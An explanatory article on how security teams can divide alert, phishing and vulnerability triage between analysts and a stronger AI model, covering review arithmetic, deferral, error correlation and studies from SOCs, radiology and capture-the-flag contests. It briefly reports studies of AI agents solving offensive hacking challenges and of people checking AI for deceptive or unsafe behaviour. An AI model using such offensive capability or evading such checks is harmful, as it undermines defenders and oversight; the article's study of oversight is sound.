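# Dividing defensive work between people and a stronger AI model: triage, deferral and second opinions

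## What are the ways to divide defensive work between people and a stronger model?

Much of the work in computer security is sorting real problems from false alarms. Monitoring software raises far more warnings than there are attacks, most of the suspicious emails that employees forward are harmless, and only some of the software flaws that outsiders report are real. For a long time, people did this sorting with the help of a few filters. AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text, which can also search logs and write up what they find) now do it too, and do some of it better than the people whose job it is. Organisations that adopt these systems often have a person check every answer, but there are other ways to divide the work. The choice affects how many attacks a team catches and whether anyone would notice if the model went wrong.

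### The jobs

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates security alerts. In triage, the first step, a junior analyst decides whether an alert points to a real intrusion or to something innocent, and passes the suspicious ones up. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work from a fourteen-month study in which two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC. For a typical alert, the analyst checks an outside address against reputation services, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and works out which device held that machine's network address at the time and whose device it was. Much of a shift goes on copying values from one browser tab into the next, and judging the alerts takes a small part of the time. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*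 (Fuchs, 2026) reports that an enterprise gets more than 3,000 alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts get no investigation, so without a model nobody would judge them.

Phishing emails try to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. Employees report emails they suspect, and an analyst decides whether each one is malicious. Large enterprises can receive hundreds or thousands of these reports a week, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft's study of its own AI agent. In a random sample from live operations, 11.88% of reported emails were malicious.

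Reports of software flaws take much longer to judge. The reviewer has to verify that an attacker could exploit the flaw, assess the possible damage and check for duplicates (survey, *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that this takes "hours to days per issue". In an earlier blog post, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, that nearly all were written with AI help, and that some 15–16% proved to be actual vulnerabilities. Valsorda, a former head of security for the Go programming language, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that possible flaws are now easy to find and the bottleneck is "assessing which ones are real". In *Maintainers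 don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), Wolf and Cochran describe a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Anthropic's figure is much higher than curl's, but the two count different things. Anthropic, whose Claude models search open-source code for flaws, had outside security firms review 6,376 findings by 2 November 2026, and the firms confirmed 94.2% of them. The firms count a bug as valid even if somebody has already reported it or it falls outside what the project tries to defend against. Stenberg's 15–16% leaves out bugs that are not vulnerabilities. Comparing a person with a model on any of these jobs requires knowing what counts as a correct answer.

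### A queue of 10,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC has 10,000 alerts and 100 of them are real threats. The share of real threats, here 1%, is the base rate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed SOC practitioners and found that in most false alarms, the tool correctly detected the behaviour it was built to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation. This example counts such alerts as harmless.

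In this example, a model and an analyst each work through the whole queue alone. The numbers are invented, but they are enough to define terms.

| | Model alone | Analyst alone |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged (of 100) | 90 | 80 |
| Harmless alerts flagged (of 9,900) | 210 | 720 |
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| Precision | 30% | 10% |

Recall is the share of real threats that a judge catches. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real threats, so for the model it is 90 out of 300. The percentage of correct answers is close to useless here, because a rule that closed every alert unread would get 99% right while missing every attack. The model gets 97.8% right and the analyst 92.6%. Missing an attack usually does far more harm than investigating a false alarm, which is why Bono's trial gave analysts four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one point for a harmless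 one.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so a model with the same skill can look excellent on one job and overwhelm people with false alarms on another. The same model still catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless cases, but its precision rises to about 85% on a queue with the base rate of Microsoft's reported emails. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, the model would raise more than 200 false alarms for each real threat it caught, and its precision would fall below half a percent.

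A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives each of 50 alerts an 80% chance of being a threat, about 40 of them should be threats. Calibration makes a model's confidence usable for deciding which cases a person should see, but it doesn't make the model good at sorting them. If 1% of the alerts in this queue are threats, a model that gave every alert a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help tell the threats from the rest.

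From here on, a stronger model is one that is more accurate than the analyst on average over the same cases, as the model in the table is. Bono's trial gives a real comparison. Analysts working without the agent had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.42. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails from which the trial drew its queues, and it scored around 0.80 on both measures in Microsoft's larger internal samples. Going by the larger samples, the agent catches about as many malicious emails as people do but raises far fewer false alarms.

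Even when a model is stronger on average, people still know better in some cases. The AI assistant that Banstola and colleagues built for the university SOC labelled 40 alerts "uncertain", and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were caused by connections to a tunnelling service, which makes a private machine reachable from outside. Analysts knew that students on this network regularly set up such tunnels, but the model had no tool for finding this out. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models rate the severity of reported flaws, likewise finds their errors "structured rather than random". A rule for dividing the work can learn to avoid such errors because they follow a pattern.

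A team also cannot assume that its model is stronger than its analysts, because AI systems built for the same job can differ widely. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared a redesigned system with five existing approaches on the same 1,247 SOC alerts. The redesigned system missed substantially fewer attacks than the others, but it still missed seven. Everything below assumes that the team has tested its model on its own alerts and found it better than its analysts.

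### One alert, four designs

Suppose a laptop on a university network triggers an alert at two in the morning by opening a tunnel to an outside machine. An intruder is copying files. The model investigates and concludes with 97% confidence that the activity is harmless.

Under full review, the baseline design, a person checks every output of the model before it takes effect. In the university SOC, an analyst reads the evidence in the model's report, approves or overrules it, closes every ticket and answers for the decision. The intruder's alert is one of 10,000 that the analyst sees. Banstola and colleagues point out that if verifying an answer takes longer than working the ticket by hand, the automation has no purpose. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" in its flaw-finding. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of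 them. Anthropic has since sent maintainers 3,225 findings without that independent check, more than the 1,862 it sent after one. Full review can also lower the share of attacks caught. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) reports a simulation in which this happened, although false alarms also fell about twentyfold.

With AI-first triage, the model assesses every case first, and the result determines which cases people see and how closely they look. Here analysts receive the 300 alerts that the model flagged. The laptop's alert is among the 9,700 that the model closed, so nobody looks at it unless it is selected for an audit, in which people check some of the cases the model has already decided. Microsoft's phishing agent follows this design. It resolves the emails it classifies as harmless and leaves the rest to analysts.

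Learned deferral uses a trained rule to decide whether the model or a person handles each case. The simplest form, confidence routing, sends a case to a person whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. If the team lets the model close alerts only at 99% confidence or above, the laptop goes to an analyst, who may well catch the intruder. (An alert picked at random from this queue is harmless 99% of the time, so the threshold is less strict than it sounds.) The software company Elastic sells a version of confidence routing that can close alerts automatically above a confidence level the customer sets, and the feature is off by default. A more elaborate rule also learns from past cases where people did better than the model, and might send every tunnel alert to an analyst, however sure the model was. Unlike AI-first triage, which sends people the cases that look dangerous, deferral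 sends them the cases they are more likely than the model to get right.

In a second-opinion protocol, the person and the model each judge the case, and a set rule handles disagreements. The analyst examines the laptop's traffic without having seen the model's verdict and calls it suspicious. This conflicts with the model's verdict, so the rule sends the case to a senior colleague. The results depend on the rule. Suppose, optimistically, that the model and the analyst in the table make their mistakes independently. If an alert counts as a threat when either of them flags it, the pair catches 98 of the 100 threats but raises more than 900 false alarms. If both must flag it, false alarms drop to about 15, but the pair catches only 72 threats. The protocol also saves no labour if the team applies it to all 10,000 alerts, so it makes most sense for a selected few alerts.

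### Two tests

Each of these designs should first be judged by how its accuracy compares with that of the model working alone, which catches 90 threats and raises 210 false alarms. Beating the unaided analyst is a much lower bar. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a model together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. Many results will be harder to judge. A team that catches 85 threats with 50 false alarms misses five more attacks than the model alone but avoids 160 needless investigations, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage an attack does.

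The other test is whether the person can still notice a wrong decision and change it. In the laptop case, someone would have to come across the model's mistake, with enough information and time to recognise it and the authority to reopen the case. In some settings the law requires this too. Having a person review every case does not guarantee it, because people can over-rely on the model, accepting a wrong answer where they would have been right unaided. Over-reliance was a central concern for the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Analysts at the university SOC, however, did use their own judgement, departing from the assistant's verdict on 36 of 108 tickets, most often by settling a case it had left uncertain. These analysts were experienced and chose which tickets to run through the assistant, so a tired newcomer facing the full queue might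 do worse.

### What this means for measuring AI's help to defenders

Researchers call what AI adds to a person's performance "uplift", and in security they have put much effort into measuring it for attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the research organisation RAND in which 157 participants attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. For completing a whole attack, the uplift was mostly too small to tell from chance. A RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to newer models working as agents, with hardly any human guidance. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour. The results were very different when an agent did the work itself than when people asked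 a chatbot for advice, but the models had also improved between the studies, so the change of roles doesn't explain the whole difference.

Sperisen and colleagues also note that AI may be helping defenders, and that "offense-only evaluations like CTFs omit this counterbalancing uplift". CTFs, or capture-the-flag challenges, are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Measuring the uplift to defenders requires trials of them at work, and the measured gain will depend on how the work is divided between people and the model.

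In Bono's trial, analysts who went through their entire queue with the agent's verdicts in view (full review) finished about 11% sooner than analysts without the agent, a difference that could easily be chance. Bono then recalculated the results as if analysts had handled only the emails the agent called malicious. They would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as the unaided group. Skipping the emails the agent called harmless accounted for 83% of that gain, so a study that allowed only full review would have missed most of it. The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the trial's 93 emails. With precision and recall at 80% and malicious emails making up a fifth of the queue, the factor is about 3.1.

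## Why can a person's review make a stronger model less accurate?

A strong model is usually right, so a reviewer has few errors to correct and many right answers to overturn by mistake. Even a careful reviewer can therefore introduce more errors than they fix, which lowers accuracy.

### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose each case has two possible answers, threat or harmless, and the model is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share c of the model's wrong answers and overturns a share h of its right ones. Under full review, the final accuracy is

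a + (1 − a)c − ah

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors but overturns only 3% of its right answers. Out of 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 150 of the model's 500 errors and overturns 285 of its 9,500 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.65%.

Review breaks even when the gain equals the loss, (1 − a)c = ah. So it helps only if c/h is greater than a/(1 − a), which is the number of right answers the model gives for each wrong one. At 95% accuracy, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. The bar rises steeply as models improve:

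| Model's accuracy | c/h must exceed | If c is 30%, h must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% |

By the same condition, a reviewer improves a model only if its accuracy, a, is below c/(c + h), which is about 91% for the reviewer above. With the same habits, this person would add almost two points to the accuracy of a model that is right 85% of the time but make the 95% model less accurate.

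A team can find out whether review raises or lowers accuracy without knowing a, c and h. Review changes nothing when the reviewer agrees with the model, so it raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrulings are right. In the example, 150 out of 435 are right, about a third. To check this, a team needs to establish the truth only in the disputed cases, which are far fewer than the total.

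The formula also shows that skill at the job isn't enough to beat the model; a reviewer must also be able to recognise when the model is wrong. A reviewer who replaces every answer with their own ends up with their own accuracy, which is lower than the model's. One who replaces only some answers, but can't tell which to replace, ends up with an accuracy between the two.

A review that lowers accuracy can still be worth having, because a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm. In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, a reviewer who reopened 30% of the model's 10 missed threats and 1% of its 9,690 correct closures would catch three more attacks and add 97 false alarms. Accuracy would drop by nearly one percentage point, but many teams would accept that. If the same reviewer also dismissed 5% of the 90 threats that the model had flagged, however, the team would miss four or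 five attacks that the model had caught, more than the three gained. A security team should therefore measure c and h separately for threats and for harmless cases.

### What happens on average

The numbers above are invented, so they don't show whether real reviewers tend to make a stronger model less accurate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The tasks came from many fields, including medicine. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to full review.

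The analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. The combination did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever party was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It outperformed both parties when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

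In one of the pooled studies, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. The first task was spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. People would have got the same 69% by following their own judgement in two cases out of nine, picked at random, and the AI in the rest. The second task, classifying pictures of birds, used the same interface and participant pool. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it. Their data fit this hypothesis but do not test it.

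Most of these experiments predate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of studies and found similar results. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so the analysis probably contains some errors.

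The second figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The other experiments could show that AI helped people, but not that the AI would have done better without them. An organisation that compares its analysts before and after they get an assistant has the same problem.

Neither average is a good guide to a particular job, because results vary enormously between experiments and the pooled measures include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. The 2024 analysis found losses in tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as in alert triage, and a small gain, indistinguishable from zero, in tasks where they created something. It also found that two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, made no significant difference. In the 2026 data, explanations were associated with larger gains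 over people alone. Combinations also came closer to the better party, or beat it, when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task. Both findings are associations across studies that differed in other ways too.

### How radiologists misread a good model

The most detailed evidence on how reviewers' reasoning goes wrong comes from medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each condition based on the image alone. Radiologists normally also have the patient's history, such as lab results and the treating doctor's notes, so they had a real chance of knowing something that wasn't in the AI's input.

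The researchers independently varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history. Most participants (159) read 60 patients' cases once each, 15 under each of the four conditions. A second group of 33 read each of their cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the cases. A third group of 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The second and third designs let the researchers compare a radiologist's opinion of the same case with and without the AI.

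Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every answer against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and had an AUC of 0.85. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with the radiologist's unaided opinion reached 0.88, so the radiologists' opinions contained useful information that the AI's probability lacked.

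Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the reviewers' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's history cut their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw a confident prediction that a condition was absent (a probability below 20%), but less accurate than they would have been without the AI when they saw an uncertain one (a probability in the middle of the range). The AI also helped in cases where the radiologists were uncertain, and hurt their accuracy where they would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong.

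Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. To find them, they compared each radiologist's estimate with that of an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability. In simplified form, their model is

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from one's own reading)

An ideal reasoner sets both b and d to 1 and counts as evidence only what the AI adds to what the reasoner already knows. The radiologists' b was smaller than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

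The first mistake, underweighting the AI's evidence, could not by itself have made anyone less accurate. A person who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, so any change it makes to their decision is for the better. The second mistake, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, can make them less accurate. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 40%. If it has detected nothing that the radiologist missed, the right estimate is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as independent evidence counts the shadow twice and arrives at 80%. Even if the radiologist gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, the estimate is still 62%. The radiologist and the AI would each have called the patient healthy on their own,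 but after seeing the AI's estimate, the radiologist diagnoses pneumonia.

Double-counting does less harm when the AI is confident. If the AI gives a patient a 1% chance of disease, and such patients are nearly always healthy, then pushing the radiologist too far towards "healthy" rarely makes the decision worse.

The researchers calculate that for most patients, the best policy would be to give the case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's answer. Showing the radiologist the AI's answer was rarely the best choice. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that reports only a probability. A language model that writes a fluent argument for its answer could shift the balance between the two mistakes.

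The balance also differs between jobs. In an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring describes a companion experiment in fact-checking. When the AI was very confident, fact-checkers who could see its score did worse than the AI would have done alone. They sometimes overruled it when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. The main cause there was overconfidence, as people behaved as if their own information was much better than it was. In the review formula, their h was too high in the cases where the model made almost no errors for them to correct.

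An essay in JAMA, which Medical Economics covered in August 2026, argues from data in medicine and elsewhere that AI alone outperforms human-AI hybrids wherever it is consistently better than people alone. The evidence supports this as a description of what usually happens when people make the final decision. The radiology result is an exception, because the formula that combined the person's and the AI's opinions of each X-ray beat the AI by a modest margin.

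### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The radiologists and fact-checkers gave the model too little weight. People can also give it too much, which keeps c low. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

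On a rubric covering diagnosis, reasoning and proposed next steps, physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The loss on the altered cases was probably about twice that, because the other three cases were the same for both groups. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

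This trial shows that training and a free choice were not enough to make physicians catch the planted errors reliably. But it had no group working without AI, so it can't separate over-reliance from mistakes the physicians would have made anyway. The model in the faulty arm also wasn't a stronger one, since half its answers contained serious errors.

An older mammogram experiment provides figures for both c and h. According to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly and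 the very experienced ones 45.5%.

The very experienced radiologists therefore had a c of about 0.46 and an h of about 0.18, which makes c/(c + h) about 72%. If they kept the same habits, their review would lower the accuracy of any model that was right more often than that. For the inexperienced group, the limit is about 49%. These limits shouldn't be applied to an alert queue, because the suggestions were fake and rating a mammogram on a scale is harder to get exactly right than a yes-or-no decision. But they show that experts can catch nearly half of a model's errors, far more than the reviewer in the opening example, and still make a good model less accurate.

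Reviewers' habits would also change as the model improved. A reviewer finds an error in about one case in 20 when the model is right 95% of the time, and one in 100 when it is right 99% of the time. Cachon, an economist of operations at the Wharton School, points out in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that employees notice how seldom careful checking makes a difference and put less effort into it, so a firm has to pay them more and more to keep checking carefully. By this argument, c falls as a rises, even though a higher a requires a better reviewer to break even. A reviewer who stops checking altogether no longer overturns right answers, so accuracy settles at the model's own level, but the organisation still pays for the review.

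### Is the model the stronger one?

In security, whether a model does better than a person varies greatly by task. Microsoft's agent raised far fewer false alarms than analysts did on phishing emails, but explaining an incident to lawyers and auditors is a different task. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested a model on it at Google in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, summarise investigators' notes from 50 closed incidents, including break-ins to cloud machines, malware and leaked passwords. Google's security analysts then compared each result with the summary a colleague had written at the time, without being told which was which.

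Across 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They found that the model had left out important details in 35% of cases and got facts wrong in 42%. They reported factual errors in the human summaries in only 4% of cases. The model made up some of its claims, such as one that a project's owner was working to improve security, which appeared nowhere in the notes. But in 41% of comparisons, the model's summary included useful details that the human one lacked.

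Here the person was stronger than the model, and adding a person helped. When analysts edited the model's draft, two colleagues who had not taken part earlier preferred the edited version to the original human summary in 77% of their judgements, and the original in 11%. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis, in which people who were better than the AI gained from working with it. But part of the margin may have arisen because the analysts who edited the drafts knew they were in a study, while the colleagues who wrote the originals were doing routine work. Kramer and colleagues had also asked analysts to write summaries from scratch during the study. It would have been fairer to compare the edited drafts with those, but the final comparison didn't include them.

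Even within this one job, analysts' preferences varied with the type of incident. They preferred the human summary 79% of the time for malware, but were evenly split for phishing and for hijacked machines that mined cryptocurrency. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, so the error rates are out of date.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison of people and agents on the same problems. It covers a 24-hour capture-the-flag event at a university, with 17 new hacking challenges worth a total of 7,700 points. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant built on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers also tested four autonomous agents on the challenges, running each agent on the same three models. The best of the twelve combinations solved 12 challenges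 and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100.

The people in the study rarely behaved like reviewers. Most had said beforehand that they wanted to understand the assistant's commands before running them, but they typically sent back a suggested command's output within 23 seconds and rejected under 1% of suggestions after looking at them. Most participants were undergraduates, and over half were novices or had no expertise, so professionals might have added more.

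Tang and colleagues report that human teams still did better than the agents at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The teams solved these challenges about 10 percentage points more often. But the agents' average includes all twelve combinations, many of which were weak. The two best each solved two of the three reverse-engineering challenges, a higher rate than the average human team's.

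A little human help did improve the best agent. Its developers gave it occasional hints on the five challenges it had failed, and it then solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it in first place. In one of the five, the agent had used up its budget trying to launch a program that needed a graphical display on a machine without one. A person told it to stop and read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code.

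This is about the most favourable setting a human helper could have. The developers already knew which answers were missing, and in a capture-the-flag contest, finding the secret text proves that the agent has solved the challenge. A human therefore can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so h is zero and any correction raises accuracy. There is no such proof that the model was right when it closes an alert as harmless.

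The contest also showed that a model's name is a poor guide to whether the model or the people are stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered the agent that came second, but it solved just 3 of 17 challenges in Cybench, another agent with less flexible tools. A security team that had tried the model only in Cybench would have concluded that its people were stronger.

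## When can a person still add accuracy to a model that is better on average?

A person adds accuracy to a stronger model only in cases that the model gets wrong and the person gets right. Average scores don't show how many such cases there are. Two analysts who are each right 80% of the time can add very different amounts of accuracy to the same model if one makes the same mistakes as the model and the other makes different ones.

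### Four kinds of case

Take 1,000 cases with two possible answers, a model that is right in 90% of them and a person who is right in 80%. Suppose first that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to slip on a case the model gets wrong than on any other. The cases then divide like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 720 | 180 |
| Model wrong | 80 | 20 |

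The choice between the person's answer and the model's matters only when exactly one of them is right. In 180 of the 1,000 cases, following the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The person can add accuracy only in the 80 cases that the person gets right and the model gets wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 980 times, so no design that ends by picking one of the two answers can exceed 98% accuracy. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the 8% the opportunity and the 18% the risk in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

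Errors are seldom independent in practice. Person and model often look at the same logs, and a careful intruder tries to look ordinary to both. Error correlation measures how far their mistakes fall on the same cases. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they coincide completely. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation is ρ, the share of cases that both get wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

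For this pair that comes to 2% plus 12% times ρ, and the ceiling is whatever remains.

| Error correlation | Only model right | Only person right | Both wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 80 | 20 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 20 | 80 | 92% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90% |

The correlation between the person's errors and the model's can't go above about 0.67 here, because the person makes twice as many errors, so at least half of them fall on cases the model gets right. At the maximum correlation, the person is wrong in every case the model gets wrong, and so adds no accuracy.

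The person is right 80% of the time in every row, but their accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong is 80% in the top row, 20% in the middle row and zero in the last. To find out whether an analyst is a useful check on the model, a team should test the analyst on cases the model got wrong.

Shi and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.41 between AI models and groups of three crowdworkers on tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by an AI. The errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, two models from different companies, had a correlation of 0.60. On those tasks, people complemented a model better than another model did. People had an opportunity to add accuracy in 12.7% of cases with Sonnet, and in 8.9% of cases in a test reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026).

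Showing people the model's work can reduce the accuracy they add. In one condition, crowdworkers chose from up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7%, against 62.5% without help), but on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy was only 20.6%, down from 36.7%. The researchers didn't assign people to conditions at random, so part of the drop may have other causes. Still, the drop would be consistent with people adopting the model's mistakes, and a comparison of overall accuracy would not have shown it.

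### Knowing whom to believe

A high ceiling on combined accuracy helps little if the team can't tell whether the model or the analyst is right. In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, always choosing whichever of them was right would catch 98 of the 100 threats and raise only about 15 false alarms, if their errors are independent. Without knowing which is right, the team could still catch 98 threats by treating an alert as a threat when either flags it, but this would raise more false alarms, while requiring both to flag it would keep false alarms to about 15 but miss more threats.

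When the person and the model disagree, the model is usually right. If their errors are independent, a model with 90% accuracy and a person with 80% disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases, and the model is right in 180 of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two disagree in 140 cases, and the person is right in only 20 of them. A rule that treats all disagreements alike does best by always following the model, which gives 90% accuracy. Exceeding that requires identifying a group of disagreements in which the person is right more than half the time.

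Confidence is the obvious clue to when a person can add accuracy, and signal detection theory, a standard model of judgement, gives an idea of how much it can help. In this theory, the person and the AI each form an impression of how suspicious a case is. The impressions are higher on average for threats than for harmless cases, but they vary around those averages in a bell curve. Each judge calls a case a threat if its impression is above a cut-off, and is more confident the further the impression is from the cut-off. The best rule weights the two impressions by their reliability and adds them.

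If threats and harmless cases are equally common and the errors are independent, that rule brings the 90% model and the 80% person to 93.7%. The gain of 3.7 points is less than half of the eight that perfect choice between them would add. At an error correlation of about 0.37, the best rule gives the person's impression no weight, although perfect choice would still reach 93.5%. So a person can be right in a fair number of the cases the model gets wrong and still add nothing to a rule that uses only confidence.

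### Is there a correlation above which nothing helps?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied which factors determine how well combined human and machine classifications perform. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, go further and state an exact limit. Their result covers every rule that takes the two answers and the two confidences and returns one team answer, which includes weighted votes and learned deferral. According to their theorem, such a rule can beat the better partner if the error correlation is below a threshold, and no such rule can if the correlation is at or above it. With b for the better partner's accuracy and w for the weaker one's, their formula for the threshold simplifies to

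ρ* ≈ (w − b + bw) / (1 − w)

Under the formula, two partners who are each right 80% of the time can gain only if their error correlation is below 3.2, not below 0.8 as the paper states. For the 90% model and 80% person, the threshold is 3.1. Neither threshold is usable, because no correlation can be higher than 1. A footnote explains that the formula is exact only near chance, meaning for partners who are right about half the time. At exactly 50%, it gives a threshold of 0.5. The formula can't be used to judge a SOC's model and analysts because they are far better than chance.

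The figure of 0.8 can also be tested without the formula. Two 80% partners whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are both wrong in 16.8% of cases, so always picking the right partner when they disagree would give 83.2% accuracy. Equal partners are each right in half of their disagreements, so choosing by confidence, or by any other clue, adds accuracy if it is right more often than a coin toss. In the bell-curve model, adding up their impressions raises accuracy to 80.2%, a tiny gain where the theorem allows none. The paper's own proof sketch also implies a limit above 0.8 for equal partners. It places the limit where confidence becomes no better than always following the stronger partner, which for equals means no better than a coin toss. In the sketch, confidence becomes that uninformative only as the correlation approaches 1.

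Pairs above the predicted threshold may still gain accuracy, but the data suggest the gain is too small to be worth having. Guo and colleagues examined 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, on pictures that could belong to any of 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average over the better partner, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which could be chance. The predicted threshold for 16 categories is about 0.19, so these results don't support the much higher figure of 0.8 for yes-or-no decisions. They also warn that their results assume reasonably calibrated confidence, which overconfident language models may not have.

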